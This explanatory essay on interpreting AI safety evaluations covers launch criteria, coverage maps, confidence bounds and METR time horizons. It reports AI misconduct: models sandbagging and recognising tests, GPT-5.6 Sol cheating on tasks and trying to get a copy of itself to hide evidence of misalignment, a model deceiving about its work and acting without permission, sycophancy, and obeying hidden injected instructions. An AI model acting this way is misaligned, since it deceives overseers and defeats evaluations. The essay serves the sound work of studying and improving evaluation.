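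The 2% figure may be too reassuring. It is valid only if the testers brought out the model's full ability. That depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting the best performance they can. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model might do in real use, because elicitation techniques and the software around models keep improving. A company should therefore set the line some way below the level of ability that worries it, and OpenAI says that it includes safety margins.

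A low score is even weaker evidence if the model can deliberately underperform. OpenAI's lowest tier for loss of control already includes a model that may subtly underperform when instructed to. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's September guidelines recommended that developers track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that block progress. When deciding on a release, a company could refuse to treat low scores as reassuring if the model recognises too many of the tests.

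### Whether one-way criteria reward easy tests

A critic could object that one-way criteria encourage easy tests, because only a demanding test might block the launch. Testers who know that a bad result will set their colleagues back by months may also stop testing a little early.

This is a real problem, but it would be worse if a good score were enough to permit release, because an easy test could then get the model released. Under the one-way rule, an easy test does little to weaken the objection. Suppose the testers make so little effort that a model at the threshold scores above the line only 30% of the time, and a model short of it 5% of the time. Of the same 100 models, 90 would score below the line, and 14 of those would be at the threshold. A low score would therefore reduce the chance that a model is at the threshold only from 20% to about 16%.

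Reviewers can check whether a test detects a dangerous ability by running it on a model that they already know has that ability. For a test of safeguards, they can use a version of the assistant with a safeguard deliberately weakened. If the test doesn't catch the problem, the company should treat the test as if it had not been run.

The launch team could also avoid a bad result by never running the test. To prevent this, the company should treat every objection as open until there is evidence against it. But a missing test shouldn't always block the release, because no developer can test every risk in every setting, and staff will learn to ignore a rule that nobody can satisfy. The decider may accept an untested risk but should have to name it, so they need a list of what was not tested.

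### Mapping what the tests covered

A coverage map is a table of risks against configurations. A configuration is a combination of tools, safeguards and ways of working in which people will use the model. Every cell has one of five labels: "tested on the release version", "tested on an earlier snapshot", "inferred from another model", "not tested" or "not testable at present". Here is a small map for the coding assistant.

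| Risk | Code and terminal, user present | The same with web access | With web access, running overnight alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a user write malware | Tested on the release version | Tested on the release version | Tested on an earlier snapshot |
| Obeys hostile instructions hidden in a file or web page | Tested on the release version | Tested on an earlier snapshot | Not tested |
| Does things the user has not authorised | Tested on the release version | Inferred from another model | Not tested |
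| Leaves security flaws in the code it writes | Tested on the release version | Tested on the release version | Inferred from another model |
| Hides an ability from its testers | Not testable at present | Not testable at present | Not testable at present |

The labels describe only what the company tested. The assistant may have performed very badly in a cell labelled "tested on the release version", so the report needs to give the findings separately. A cell should get that label only if the test used the snapshot, tools and safeguards that customers will have.

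The decider can use the map to change the question. The company has no direct evidence about overnight work on the release version, so the decider could exclude overnight work from the release by requiring a user to be present. That leaves two weak cells under web access. The company could repeat those tests on snapshot 14, or launch without web access and add it later.

Evidence from an earlier snapshot or another model can be useful, but newer models sometimes do worse. thezvi quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, about the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI would have missed these problems if it had inferred the new model's behaviour from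 the old one's results.

The overnight column is also based on a real problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that a model that works for a long time has more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use of such a model, OpenAI saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. The company paused access, built new evaluations from those failures, and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

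If a company labels something "not testable at present", it should have to say what is missing, because the label is also tempting when a test is merely expensive. OpenAI gives a good reason for nuclear weapons development, which nobody can fully study outside a classified setting. For harmful manipulation, it expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand. Testers can look for hidden abilities in the coding assistant, but if they find none, they can't tell whether the model has none or has concealed them. Whatever the reason, the company should say what it will watch for after release.

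A broad label can also make a shallow test look thorough. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic warned that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how models behave in real situations. A model might refuse a request at first, then comply after the user gradually changes the context. If the malware tests used only single prompts, the map should have a separate column for long conversations, labelled "not tested".

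The map also includes only risks that somebody thought of. thezvi has a similar worry about OpenAI's guidelines, which rely on listing the dangers. A pre-mortem may add a few rows, but a decider who sees a full table should remember that it still leaves out any risk nobody has imagined.

### The STREAM reporting standard

The coverage map records which tests exist, but reviewers need more detail to judge whether each test is good. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for what developers should report about benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies, and provide a three-page template. They think extending the standard to areas such as cybersecurity would be relatively straightforward.

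The standard has six parts. Developers begin with threat relevance: they explain which danger the test relates to, give an example question and answer, and state what results would "rule in" or "rule out" a worrying ability. They then describe the test, including the number of questions and who or what graded the answers. If people graded the answers, developers report how far they agreed. If another model did, developers report whether anyone compared its grades with those of humans or other automated graders.

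The third part covers elicitation. Developers identify the exact model version, the active safeguards and the techniques they used to get the best performance. Under model performance, they give typical and best scores, the uncertainty, the number of runs and results under alternative conditions. They also compare the model with people, or explain why that would be unsuitable and offer another comparison. Without a comparison, readers can't tell whether 60% on a virology test is the level of a student or a specialist.

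The last part, on interpretation, matters most for a release decision. Developers state their overall conclusion, connect it to the evidence and predict how performance may change in the near future. They also give "falsification" conditions, results that would have led them to a different conclusion, and say whether they registered these before the test. For the coding assistant, a condition might read: "We would have concluded that the assistant gives attackers substantial help if 3 of our 20 novices had produced working malware." If developers can't write such a sentence, the test probably didn't influence their conclusion.

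Developers also report how much time they allowed for interpreting the results before deployment. McCaslin and colleagues point out that teams often conduct and review these tests under intense time pressure, which makes mistakes more likely. If reviewers had one afternoon to study the results of a month of tests, the decider should know that before relying on their conclusion.

Finally, developers describe any notable disagreements about what the results mean. Suppose one biologist on the review team thinks the model gives dangerous help and four colleagues think it doesn't. A summary reading "the team concluded that the risk is low" would hide the disagreement that the person deciding on the release most needs to examine.

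Some details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave these out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body. Inside the company, the decider should normally be able to see the full report.

STREAM covers how well developers report their tests, not the quality of the tests or of the conclusions developers draw from them. A company could satisfy every item by fully describing a useless test, but the description would give a reviewer a good chance of noticing that the test was useless.

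### What published reports leave out

McCaslin and colleagues developed the standard partly because earlier studies had found serious gaps in developers' public reports. The reports often omit basic details of method, and some developers modify a published test without clearly explaining the changes. For its o3 model, for example, OpenAI turned a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols into an open-ended one. This made the test harder and more realistic, but outsiders can't properly interpret a score on a modified test unless the developer documents the changes.

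Comparisons with people are often poor too. McCaslin and colleagues cite Wei and colleagues on reports that call a model "above human average" without making clear how expert the humans were. Righetti found that some reports give no human comparison even where one would be highly relevant.

Readers also often can't tell what caused a low score. The model may lack the ability, the testers may not have tried hard enough to bring it out, or the safeguards may have blocked answers the model could have given. Bowen and colleagues criticise developers that report results only with safeguards in place. Those results may make a model seem less dangerous than it will be once users find a jailbreak.

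Suppose the coding assistant completes 3 of 50 malware tasks with its safeguards on. If it also completes only 3 with them off, it has little ability to write malware, at least that the testers could elicit. If it completes 40 with them off, it is good at writing malware, and the company is relying almost entirely on refusal training and the filter to prevent misuse. Readers can't distinguish these cases if the report gives only the first number, and a new jailbreak would be an emergency only in the second case.

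The decider therefore needs both numbers, and which one to emphasise depends on how the model will be released. For a model that stays on the company's own computers, the result with safeguards describes ordinary use. If the company plans to publish the weights, the result without safeguards is the better guide, because people who download the model can run it without the company's filter and try to train away its refusals.

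## Reporting each result with its uncertainty

Suppose testers send snapshot 14 of the coding assistant 300 requests for help with malware, with all the safeguards on, and none of its answers would help anyone build a working program. The launch team wants to write "0% harmful" in the evaluation report. The count is accurate, but the true rate of harmful answers could be well above zero, and the decider needs to know how high it could be.

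### What a clean run can rule out

A model that rarely gives harmful answers will often get through 300 prompts without giving one. If p is the true rate of harmful answers and the prompts are independent trials, meaning that one answer doesn't change the odds for the next, the chance of 300 harmless answers in a row is (1 − p)^300. That chance is 74% if the true rate is 1 in 1,000, and about 1 in 5 million if it is 1 in 20.

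Statisticians usually look for the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

- (1 − p)^300 = 0.05
- 1 − p = 0.05^(1/300) = 0.9901
- p = 0.0099, or about 1%

The 95% upper bound is 1%. If the true rate were higher than that, fewer than 1 in 20 tests like this one would come out clean. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 1%. To calculate that chance, reviewers would also have to say how likely they thought each possible rate was before the test.

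When a test has no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives an approximate 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate, p. This works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, when p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. For 300 prompts with no failures, the bound is about 3/300, or 1%.

If the 40 business customers send 500 requests a day that involve malware, the test result is consistent with anywhere from zero to about 5 harmful answers a day.

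### Ten wordings of one scenario

Test writers often produce a large set of prompts by rewording a small set. This is useful because a model may refuse a request in one phrasing and accept it in another. The Frontier Model Forum's technical report on industry practice, *Frontier Capability Assessments*, lists repeated runs with varied prompts among the ways to get consistent results. But ten wordings of one request provide less evidence than ten different requests. A model that refuses a polite request for a program that records keystrokes will probably refuse a blunt one too.

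Suppose the 300 prompts are 30 scenarios in 10 wordings each. The correlation within a scenario describes how closely the results for its wordings agree. At 0, the result for one wording gives no clue to the others, and at 1, all ten always come out the same. Statisticians use the correlation to calculate a "design effect", the factor by which clustering shrinks a sample. With a correlation of 0.5:

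- Design effect: 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5
- Effective sample: 300 / 5.5 = about 55 independent prompts
- Upper bound: 1 − 0.05^(1/54.5) = 5.34%, or about 5%

The bound is approximate because the design effect was derived for averages, not for clean runs. Still, it is about five times the figure the launch team would get by treating the prompts as independent.

The testers can't estimate the correlation from a clean run, in which every answer is the same. They could estimate it from an earlier snapshot or a version with weakened safeguards that gave some harmful answers. Without such data, they could cautiously assume a correlation of 1. The test then counts as 30 trials, and the bound is almost 10%.

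In real tests, results from repeated runs of the same task can be strongly correlated. METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI models can do, runs each of its tasks six times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on each of the mixed tasks, the correlation between runs of the same task would be about two-thirds, and six runs of one task would give about as much information as 1.4 independent runs.

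The same arithmetic applies to the 500 attempts to make the coding assistant leak passwords. If the attempts use only 10 tricks, and each trick either always works or never does, they count as 10 trials. Even with no leaks, as many as 26% of the tricks that attackers use might work.

### Graders that miss harmful answers

Companies often use another model to judge whether each answer is harmful. If that model detects only 80% of harmful answers, the rate it reports is 0.8 times the true rate, p. The test's limit of 5.34% then applies to 0.8p, so the limit on p is 5.34% / 0.8, or 6.7%.

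| Assumptions | Effective number of trials | 95% upper bound | Harmful answers a day, from 500 relevant requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent prompts, perfect grader | 300 | 1.0% | Up to 5 |
| 30 scenarios in 10 wordings, correlation 0.5, perfect grader | 55 | 5.3% | Up to 27 |
| The same prompts, and a grader that catches 80% | 55 | 6.7% | Up to 33 |

The grader's 80% catch rate is an estimate. If experts marked 50 answers as harmful and the grader caught 40 of them, the 95% interval for that rate is about 67% to 89%. At 67%, the upper bound on the share of harmful answers rises to 8%.

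Dividing by 0.8 also works only if the grader misses harmful answers roughly at random. A grader that looks for complete programs might miss every case in which the assistant supplies malware in harmless-looking pieces, and evaluators then couldn't use the test to estimate how often this happens. For a set of 300, experts can avoid much of the problem by reading all the answers. False alarms matter less because staff can read the few answers that the grader flags.

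### Evidence for very low rates

A company may want to claim that the rate of a severe harm is below 1 in 10,000. The shortcut requires 3/n to equal 1/10,000, so the testers need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 47,000 in total. If the grader catches only 80% of failures and the testers see none, they need 37,500.

Rewording the same scenarios won't lower the upper bound enough. A test with 30 scenarios in 1,000 wordings each has 30,000 prompts, but if the correlation is still 0.5, its effective sample is 60. The upper bound is then about 5%, hardly better than with 10 wordings. The testers would have to write thousands of different scenarios, and it isn't clear that anyone could think of that many.

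Customers' requests could supply some of the missing evidence. In the 90-day release, the 40 businesses would send 45,000 requests that touch on malware, but many would come from the same programmers and few from attackers. Older industries face a similar problem. An aircraft maker would need three billion flight-hours without a particular failure to show by testing alone that it occurs less than once in a billion hours. A claim about a very rare failure therefore also needs evidence about how engineers designed the system and what would contain the failure. If the company has only the 300 prompts, it should report a rate below about 7%.

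### Scores that depend on the testers' effort

These bounds account for random variation in sampling and known faults in the grader, but not for weak elicitation, which makes a score on a test of dangerous ability only a lower bound. Taking more samples with the same weak prompt would narrow the interval, but the estimate would still be too low.

To reduce this problem, METR first tests a model on a small development set of tasks. Its staff choose the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps, and they fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They run the larger test set only after this, so that they don't tune the software to the tasks that determine the score. Afterwards they check whether the model had enough tokens, the units of text it reads and writes. The process typically takes at least one to two weeks, and a company that allows only two days will probably get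 a lower score.

A report can show roughly how loose the lower bound is by giving the score at several levels of effort. Suppose the assistant, with its safeguards off, completes 12 of 50 malware tasks with a small token budget, 20 with four times as much and 29 with sixteen times as much. The score was still rising when the testers stopped, so an attacker who could pay for more computing would probably complete more tasks. If it had levelled off at 20, reviewers could be more confident that extra computing alone wouldn't help, though a new technique still might.

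A score can also overstate a model's ability. If the test questions were in the training data, the model may have memorised the answers. The Frontier Model Forum's list of good practices includes a check for this.

For a test of safeguards, more effort means trying harder to break them. The clean result on 300 prompts describes how the assistant responds to those testers. A patient attacker could succeed more often than they did, so the attacker's success rate may be above 6.7% even if the calculation is correct.

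### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave better during the test. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, as has exploiting loopholes in evaluations, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release. A larger sample doesn't solve this problem. If the assistant refuses to write malware only when a request looks like a test, 30,000 harmless answers would give a tight bound on the rate of harmful answers to test prompts, but almost no information about how it answers customers.

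METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, the text the model writes while working toward an answer, as part of its assessment. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, and it also revealed many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading.

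This kind of check may get harder as models improve. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes experiments in which a monitoring model looked for agents pursuing a second task alongside the official one. The monitor's accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models. A company testing its strongest model has no stronger model to use as a monitor.

A reduction in bad behaviour can be hard to interpret too. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment and showed substantial awareness of its situation. Incidents inside OpenAI included the model trying to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and shared these incidents. METR would worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.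 METR says ruling this out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which testers don't get in a traditional pre-release evaluation.

The report can at least state how often the model's reasoning mentions a test, and give the result for the other runs separately. If the model mentions a test in 90 of the 300 runs, the other 210 support an upper bound of 1.4% before any allowance for clustering or grader error. That bound is still too low if the model sometimes recognises a test without mentioning it.

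### What a time horizon measures

Several kinds of uncertainty can affect a single number, such as METR's best-known measurement, the time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model should succeed with a given reliability. If a model has a 50% time horizon of 2 hours, METR predicts that it will succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert 2 hours. The time horizon measures how difficult a task the model can handle, not how long it can work alone. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

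METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then gives the tasks to the model and fits a curve to the results. If h is the 50% horizon and t is the human time for a task, the curve can be written as:

- Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

The number b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one-half whatever the value of b. If a model has a 50% horizon of 2 hours and a b of 1, its chance of success is 80% on 30-minute tasks, so its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. A decider who reads "2-hour time horizon" without the percentage could easily expect the model to be far more reliable than it is.

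The human times are also uncertain. In the blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that including this uncertainty widens the intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore more robust than any single horizon, which is awkward for someone deciding on a release, who has to judge one model.

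Equal proportional increases in a model's time horizon may not represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to data from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model can therefore move from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

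### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy to improve its result. In some submissions, Sol included code designed to reveal a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

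The time horizon depended mostly on what METR did with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval became very wide. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, even though all three come from the same model and the same tasks. Someone who saw only "11.3 hours (5 to 40)" would not know how much the estimate depends on the scoring rule.

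How to score cheating depends on what the decision-maker wants to know. Counting it as failure probably understates Sol's ability to do the work, because Sol might have solved some of the tasks honestly, while counting it as success gives Sol credit for work it didn't do. For a decision about cyber risk, though, finding and stealing a hidden answer is evidence of a relevant skill, and evaluators should report it separately.

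METR did not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend. The judgment may well be sound, but an evaluation report should make clear that the time horizon did little to support it.

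### Claude Mythos Preview and the limit of the test

METR had too few hard tasks to measure Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, precisely. It estimated the model's 50% time horizon as "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added an early version of the model to its chart in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

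The true value could be below 16 hours, since the interval starts at 8.5 hours, but readers could easily take "at least 16 hours" as a guarantee that it isn't. The 16-hour figure is the point beyond which METR doesn't trust its tasks to measure a model, while the interval reflects the limited sample of tasks. An evaluation report should explain both limits.

The top of the interval is high because the model fails too few tasks for testers to determine the length at which it fails half the time. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, many different curves fit the results about equally well. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, already had an interval of 5 to 66 hours, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). If a company's rules require stronger safeguards at a horizon of 40 hours, that threshold falls inside both models' intervals, so the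 measurement can't rule out that either model has crossed it.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

### Test tasks unlike real work

An estimate can be precise for the tasks in a test and still be a poor guide to real use. METR's original tasks have clear goals, and a computer can score them. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, stresses other differences from real use that METR acknowledges: the tasks involve no other agents, and few require a model to use a limited resource efficiently. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when graders judge the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic test.

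Other evidence suggests that the difference is large. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research institute. None met the institute's standard for an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its index of AI capabilities.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Horizons projected from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. The comparison is weaker because the benchmark figures are extrapolated from a general capability score and because Naam himself adjusted OpenAI's data to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. He also notes that a specialist may be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers who set the benchmark times. Correcting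 for a full tenfold difference would still leave the projected horizons three to four times as long as those inside the companies.

This gives a launch team less reason than it might seem to conclude that a worrying score on a cyber test overstates the danger. Results on METR's newer tasks suggest that models lag mainly where success is a matter of judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Coding is different because a computer can check many of the solutions, and an attacker can likewise check whether malware runs. Attackers can also use a model only for the tasks it handles well.

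Safeguard tests usually make a model look safer than it is, because real users will phrase requests in ways the testers never tried.

### How to write the entry

METR reported its results for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, in a good form. It gave the range for the 50% time horizon first, 75 to 350 minutes, followed by the point estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes in brackets. It also named the dangers its conclusion covered and disclosed that OpenAI had to review and approve the post.

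Each result in an evaluation report should include the estimate, the interval, the conditions, the known direction of bias and what would change the result. The table gives an entry for the coding assistant and one for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Part | Coding assistant, malware requests | GPT-5.6 Sol, software tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 0 harmful answers in 300 prompts | 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours without those runs, over 270 hours if it counts as success |
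| Interval | 95% upper bound of about 7%, treating the 30 scenarios as 55 independent trials and assuming that the grader catches 80% of harmful answers | 5 to 40 hours with cheating as failure; 13 to 11,400 hours without those runs; no reliable interval with cheating as success |
| Conditions | Snapshot 14, filter and monitor on, single prompts, graded by another model | METR's Time Horizon 1.1 tasks and standard agent software; OpenAI reviewed the report before publication |
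| Direction of bias | Probably too low, because attackers will try harder than the testers did and can spread a request over a long conversation | Probably too low with cheating as failure and too high with cheating as success; tasks are tidier than real work |
| What would change it | Any harmful answer, a new jailbreak, a measured correlation well above 0.5, or results from 200 new scenarios | A repeat with the loopholes closed and clearer instructions against cheating, or more long tasks that the model fails |

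The coding assistant's entry covers only the configuration in its third row, and anything outside that belongs on the coverage map. If testers don't know the direction of a bias, they should write "unknown", because reviewers may take a blank cell to mean there is no bias.

Some readers will see only a summary, and how they interpret an interval depends partly on how it is displayed. If the summary has room for only one sentence about the result, the company could write, "We found no harmful answers in 300 prompts, but the true rate could be as high as about 7%, and a determined attacker would probably succeed more often than our testers did."

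## How reviewers overread scores

Reviewers can overread even a careful entry in an evaluation report, drawing a stronger or wider conclusion than the test supports. Suppose they are discussing the coding assistant's malware entry, which includes an upper bound of about 7%. Someone says, "So malware is fine," and nobody objects because they have eleven more results to get through.

### What happens in the meeting

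A reviewer who says "malware is fine" has turned "we saw no failure" into "it is safe". People tend to do this when they repeat a result from memory, forgetting first the number of prompts and then the conditions. OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra* contains a figure that readers could easily treat this way. In a test of difficult or impossible tasks, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra did so 0% of the time. In the same post, Astra scored 2.4% on an internal safety benchmark for computer use, where a perfect model would score zero, so a reader would be overreading the 0% result if they concluded that Astra stays within its limits.

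Reviewers also carry a result over to a use that nobody tested. One untested cell on the coding assistant's coverage map covers whether it obeys hostile instructions while running alone overnight. When someone raises this, an engineer replies that the assistant did well with web access. That is true and sounds like an answer, so the group moves on as if the assistant had passed. The chair can catch this by asking which cell the result came from.

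An average score can hide a failure rate in one category that should stop a launch. Suppose testers send an assistant 950 prompts about everyday misuse and 50 with hostile instructions hidden in files. It fails 5 of the first set and 15 of the second, so its overall failure rate is only 2%, even though it fails 30% of the prompts with hidden instructions.

- Overall: 20 failures in 1,000 prompts, or 2%
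- Hidden instructions: 15 failures in 50 prompts, or 30%

A slide reading "98% safe" would be arithmetically correct, but attackers would use hidden instructions. The average also depends on how many prompts the testers happened to write for each category. With 500 prompts in each category and the same failure rates, the assistant would have scored about 85%.

An unchanged average can also hide changes in specific abilities. TNW's news article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, gave Astra and Sol the same score, 61, on its general index. Yet Astra's hallucination rate on the firm's knowledge benchmark was 51%, down from Sol's 92%, while it did worse than Sol at banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents, differences that would matter to a bank deciding whether to switch models.

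Reviewers also mistake a benchmark's name for what it measures. A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks, and its name has to be short. If a report labels fifty malware exercises "cyber offence", reviewers soon start discussing how good the model is at cyber offence as a whole, which also includes choosing targets, stealing passwords and staying hidden. Asking someone to read one of the exercises aloud usually brings the discussion back to what the testers did.

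Finally, reviewers discount warnings that have no number. Suppose a tester who has spent a week with the model says it has started agreeing with everything she proposes. Someone asks how often, and she doesn't know because she wasn't counting. The discussion then returns to the table of results, which has no row for her concern. The question was fair, but the problem could still be common even though she didn't count how often it happened.

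### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI discounted a warning of this kind in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o. GPT-4o was then the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before launching the update. Offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. So did A/B tests, which compared ratings and usage from a small number of users trying the new version with those for the old one. Some expert testers, however, felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between the good numbers and what it called its testers' "subjective flags", and it launched the update.

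The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The good results were weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy, so the offline results had little bearing on it. The problem with the A/B tests was less obvious. They used thumbs-up ratings from users, and the updated model had been trained partly to earn those same ratings. A model that had learned to please people would do well in those tests whether it had become more helpful or only more flattering.

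OpenAI's two public accounts differ on whether it had been warned. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI blames too much attention to short-term feedback and doesn't mention the testers' doubts. In the second, published three days later, it calls the launch decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI then changed its review rules so that hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems can also block a launch. Previously, the safety evaluations that could block a launch had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, while tests for problems such as deception were mainly used to track progress. OpenAI also committed to block launches over qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its deployment process and planned an optional trial phase before some launches for users who want to give feedback.

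It is harder to say how much weight the testers' doubts deserved at the time. They had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. If they felt uneasy about half of all updates, blocking all of those would have delayed many harmless changes. OpenAI's accounts don't include how many updates worried the testers but caused no trouble, so nobody outside the company can tell how good the testers' instincts were.

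### The Challenger launch meeting

A similar gap in the evidence affected the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, advised NASA by teleconference not to launch the next morning. They feared that freezing weather would make the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster joints, too stiff to seal quickly. They recommended waiting until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer, since 53°F was the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. NASA managers challenged the evidence. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

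The engineers' charts showed hot gas leaking past the seals on the flight at 53°F, but also on one at 75°F, which made temperature look unimportant. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, later pointed out what was missing. The seven flights with O-ring damage, taken alone, show no clear pattern. The 17 flights without damage reveal one:

| O-ring temperature | Flights | Flights with damage |
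|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance of the four coldest flights all being among the seven damaged ones would be 35 in 10,626, or about 1 in 300.

In *Visual Explanations* (1997), Edward Tufte, who writes about the display of data, argued that a chart of every flight in order of temperature would have made the danger plain. Wade Robison and colleagues rejected this in *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002), a paper co-written by Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had argued against the launch. They wrote that Tufte had misunderstood the engineers' case, that his own chart mixed O-ring temperatures with air temperatures, and that the engineers did not have all the data for such a chart that night.

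Tufte is right that the uneventful flights contain much of the evidence, but a better chart might not have stopped the launch. The engineers also argued that no shuttle had flown with O-rings that cold, a point that needed no chart. This argument failed because the managers expected the engineers to prove that the launch was unsafe. Under one-way criteria, the lack of data below 53°F would have left the objection open.

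Reviewers at a release gate can make the same mistake with incident reports. If the safety team presents six cases in which a model deleted files without permission, reviewers also need to see the sessions in which it didn't. By comparing them, reviewers might find that all six deletions happened in the few sessions longer than eight hours.

### SWE-bench Verified

Complete data can still mislead if the test is faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects, with automatic tests that check each solution. To create it in 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems, then removed the faulty ones. Companies then widely used the scores to measure how well models could do software engineering on their own.

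In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% of the problems had serious faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve fairly. In one, the tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a model could fix the bug and still fail.

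The 59.4% figure is easy to overread because it applies only to the 138 audited problems. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500, so a model that knew nothing about the hidden tests could hardly score above 84%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which may have been because models were already close to the highest score that the faulty tests allowed. A reviewer could have taken the small rise as a sign that models were improving more slowly.

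Memorization, by contrast, raised scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, or about 6 percentage points of its score on the full set. Its reasoning on one of them included details from the software's release notes that weren't in the problem description. OpenAI probed three models from different companies, and each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. A score of 80% might therefore be too low because of faulty tests or too high because of memorization, and reviewers can't tell which from the score alone.

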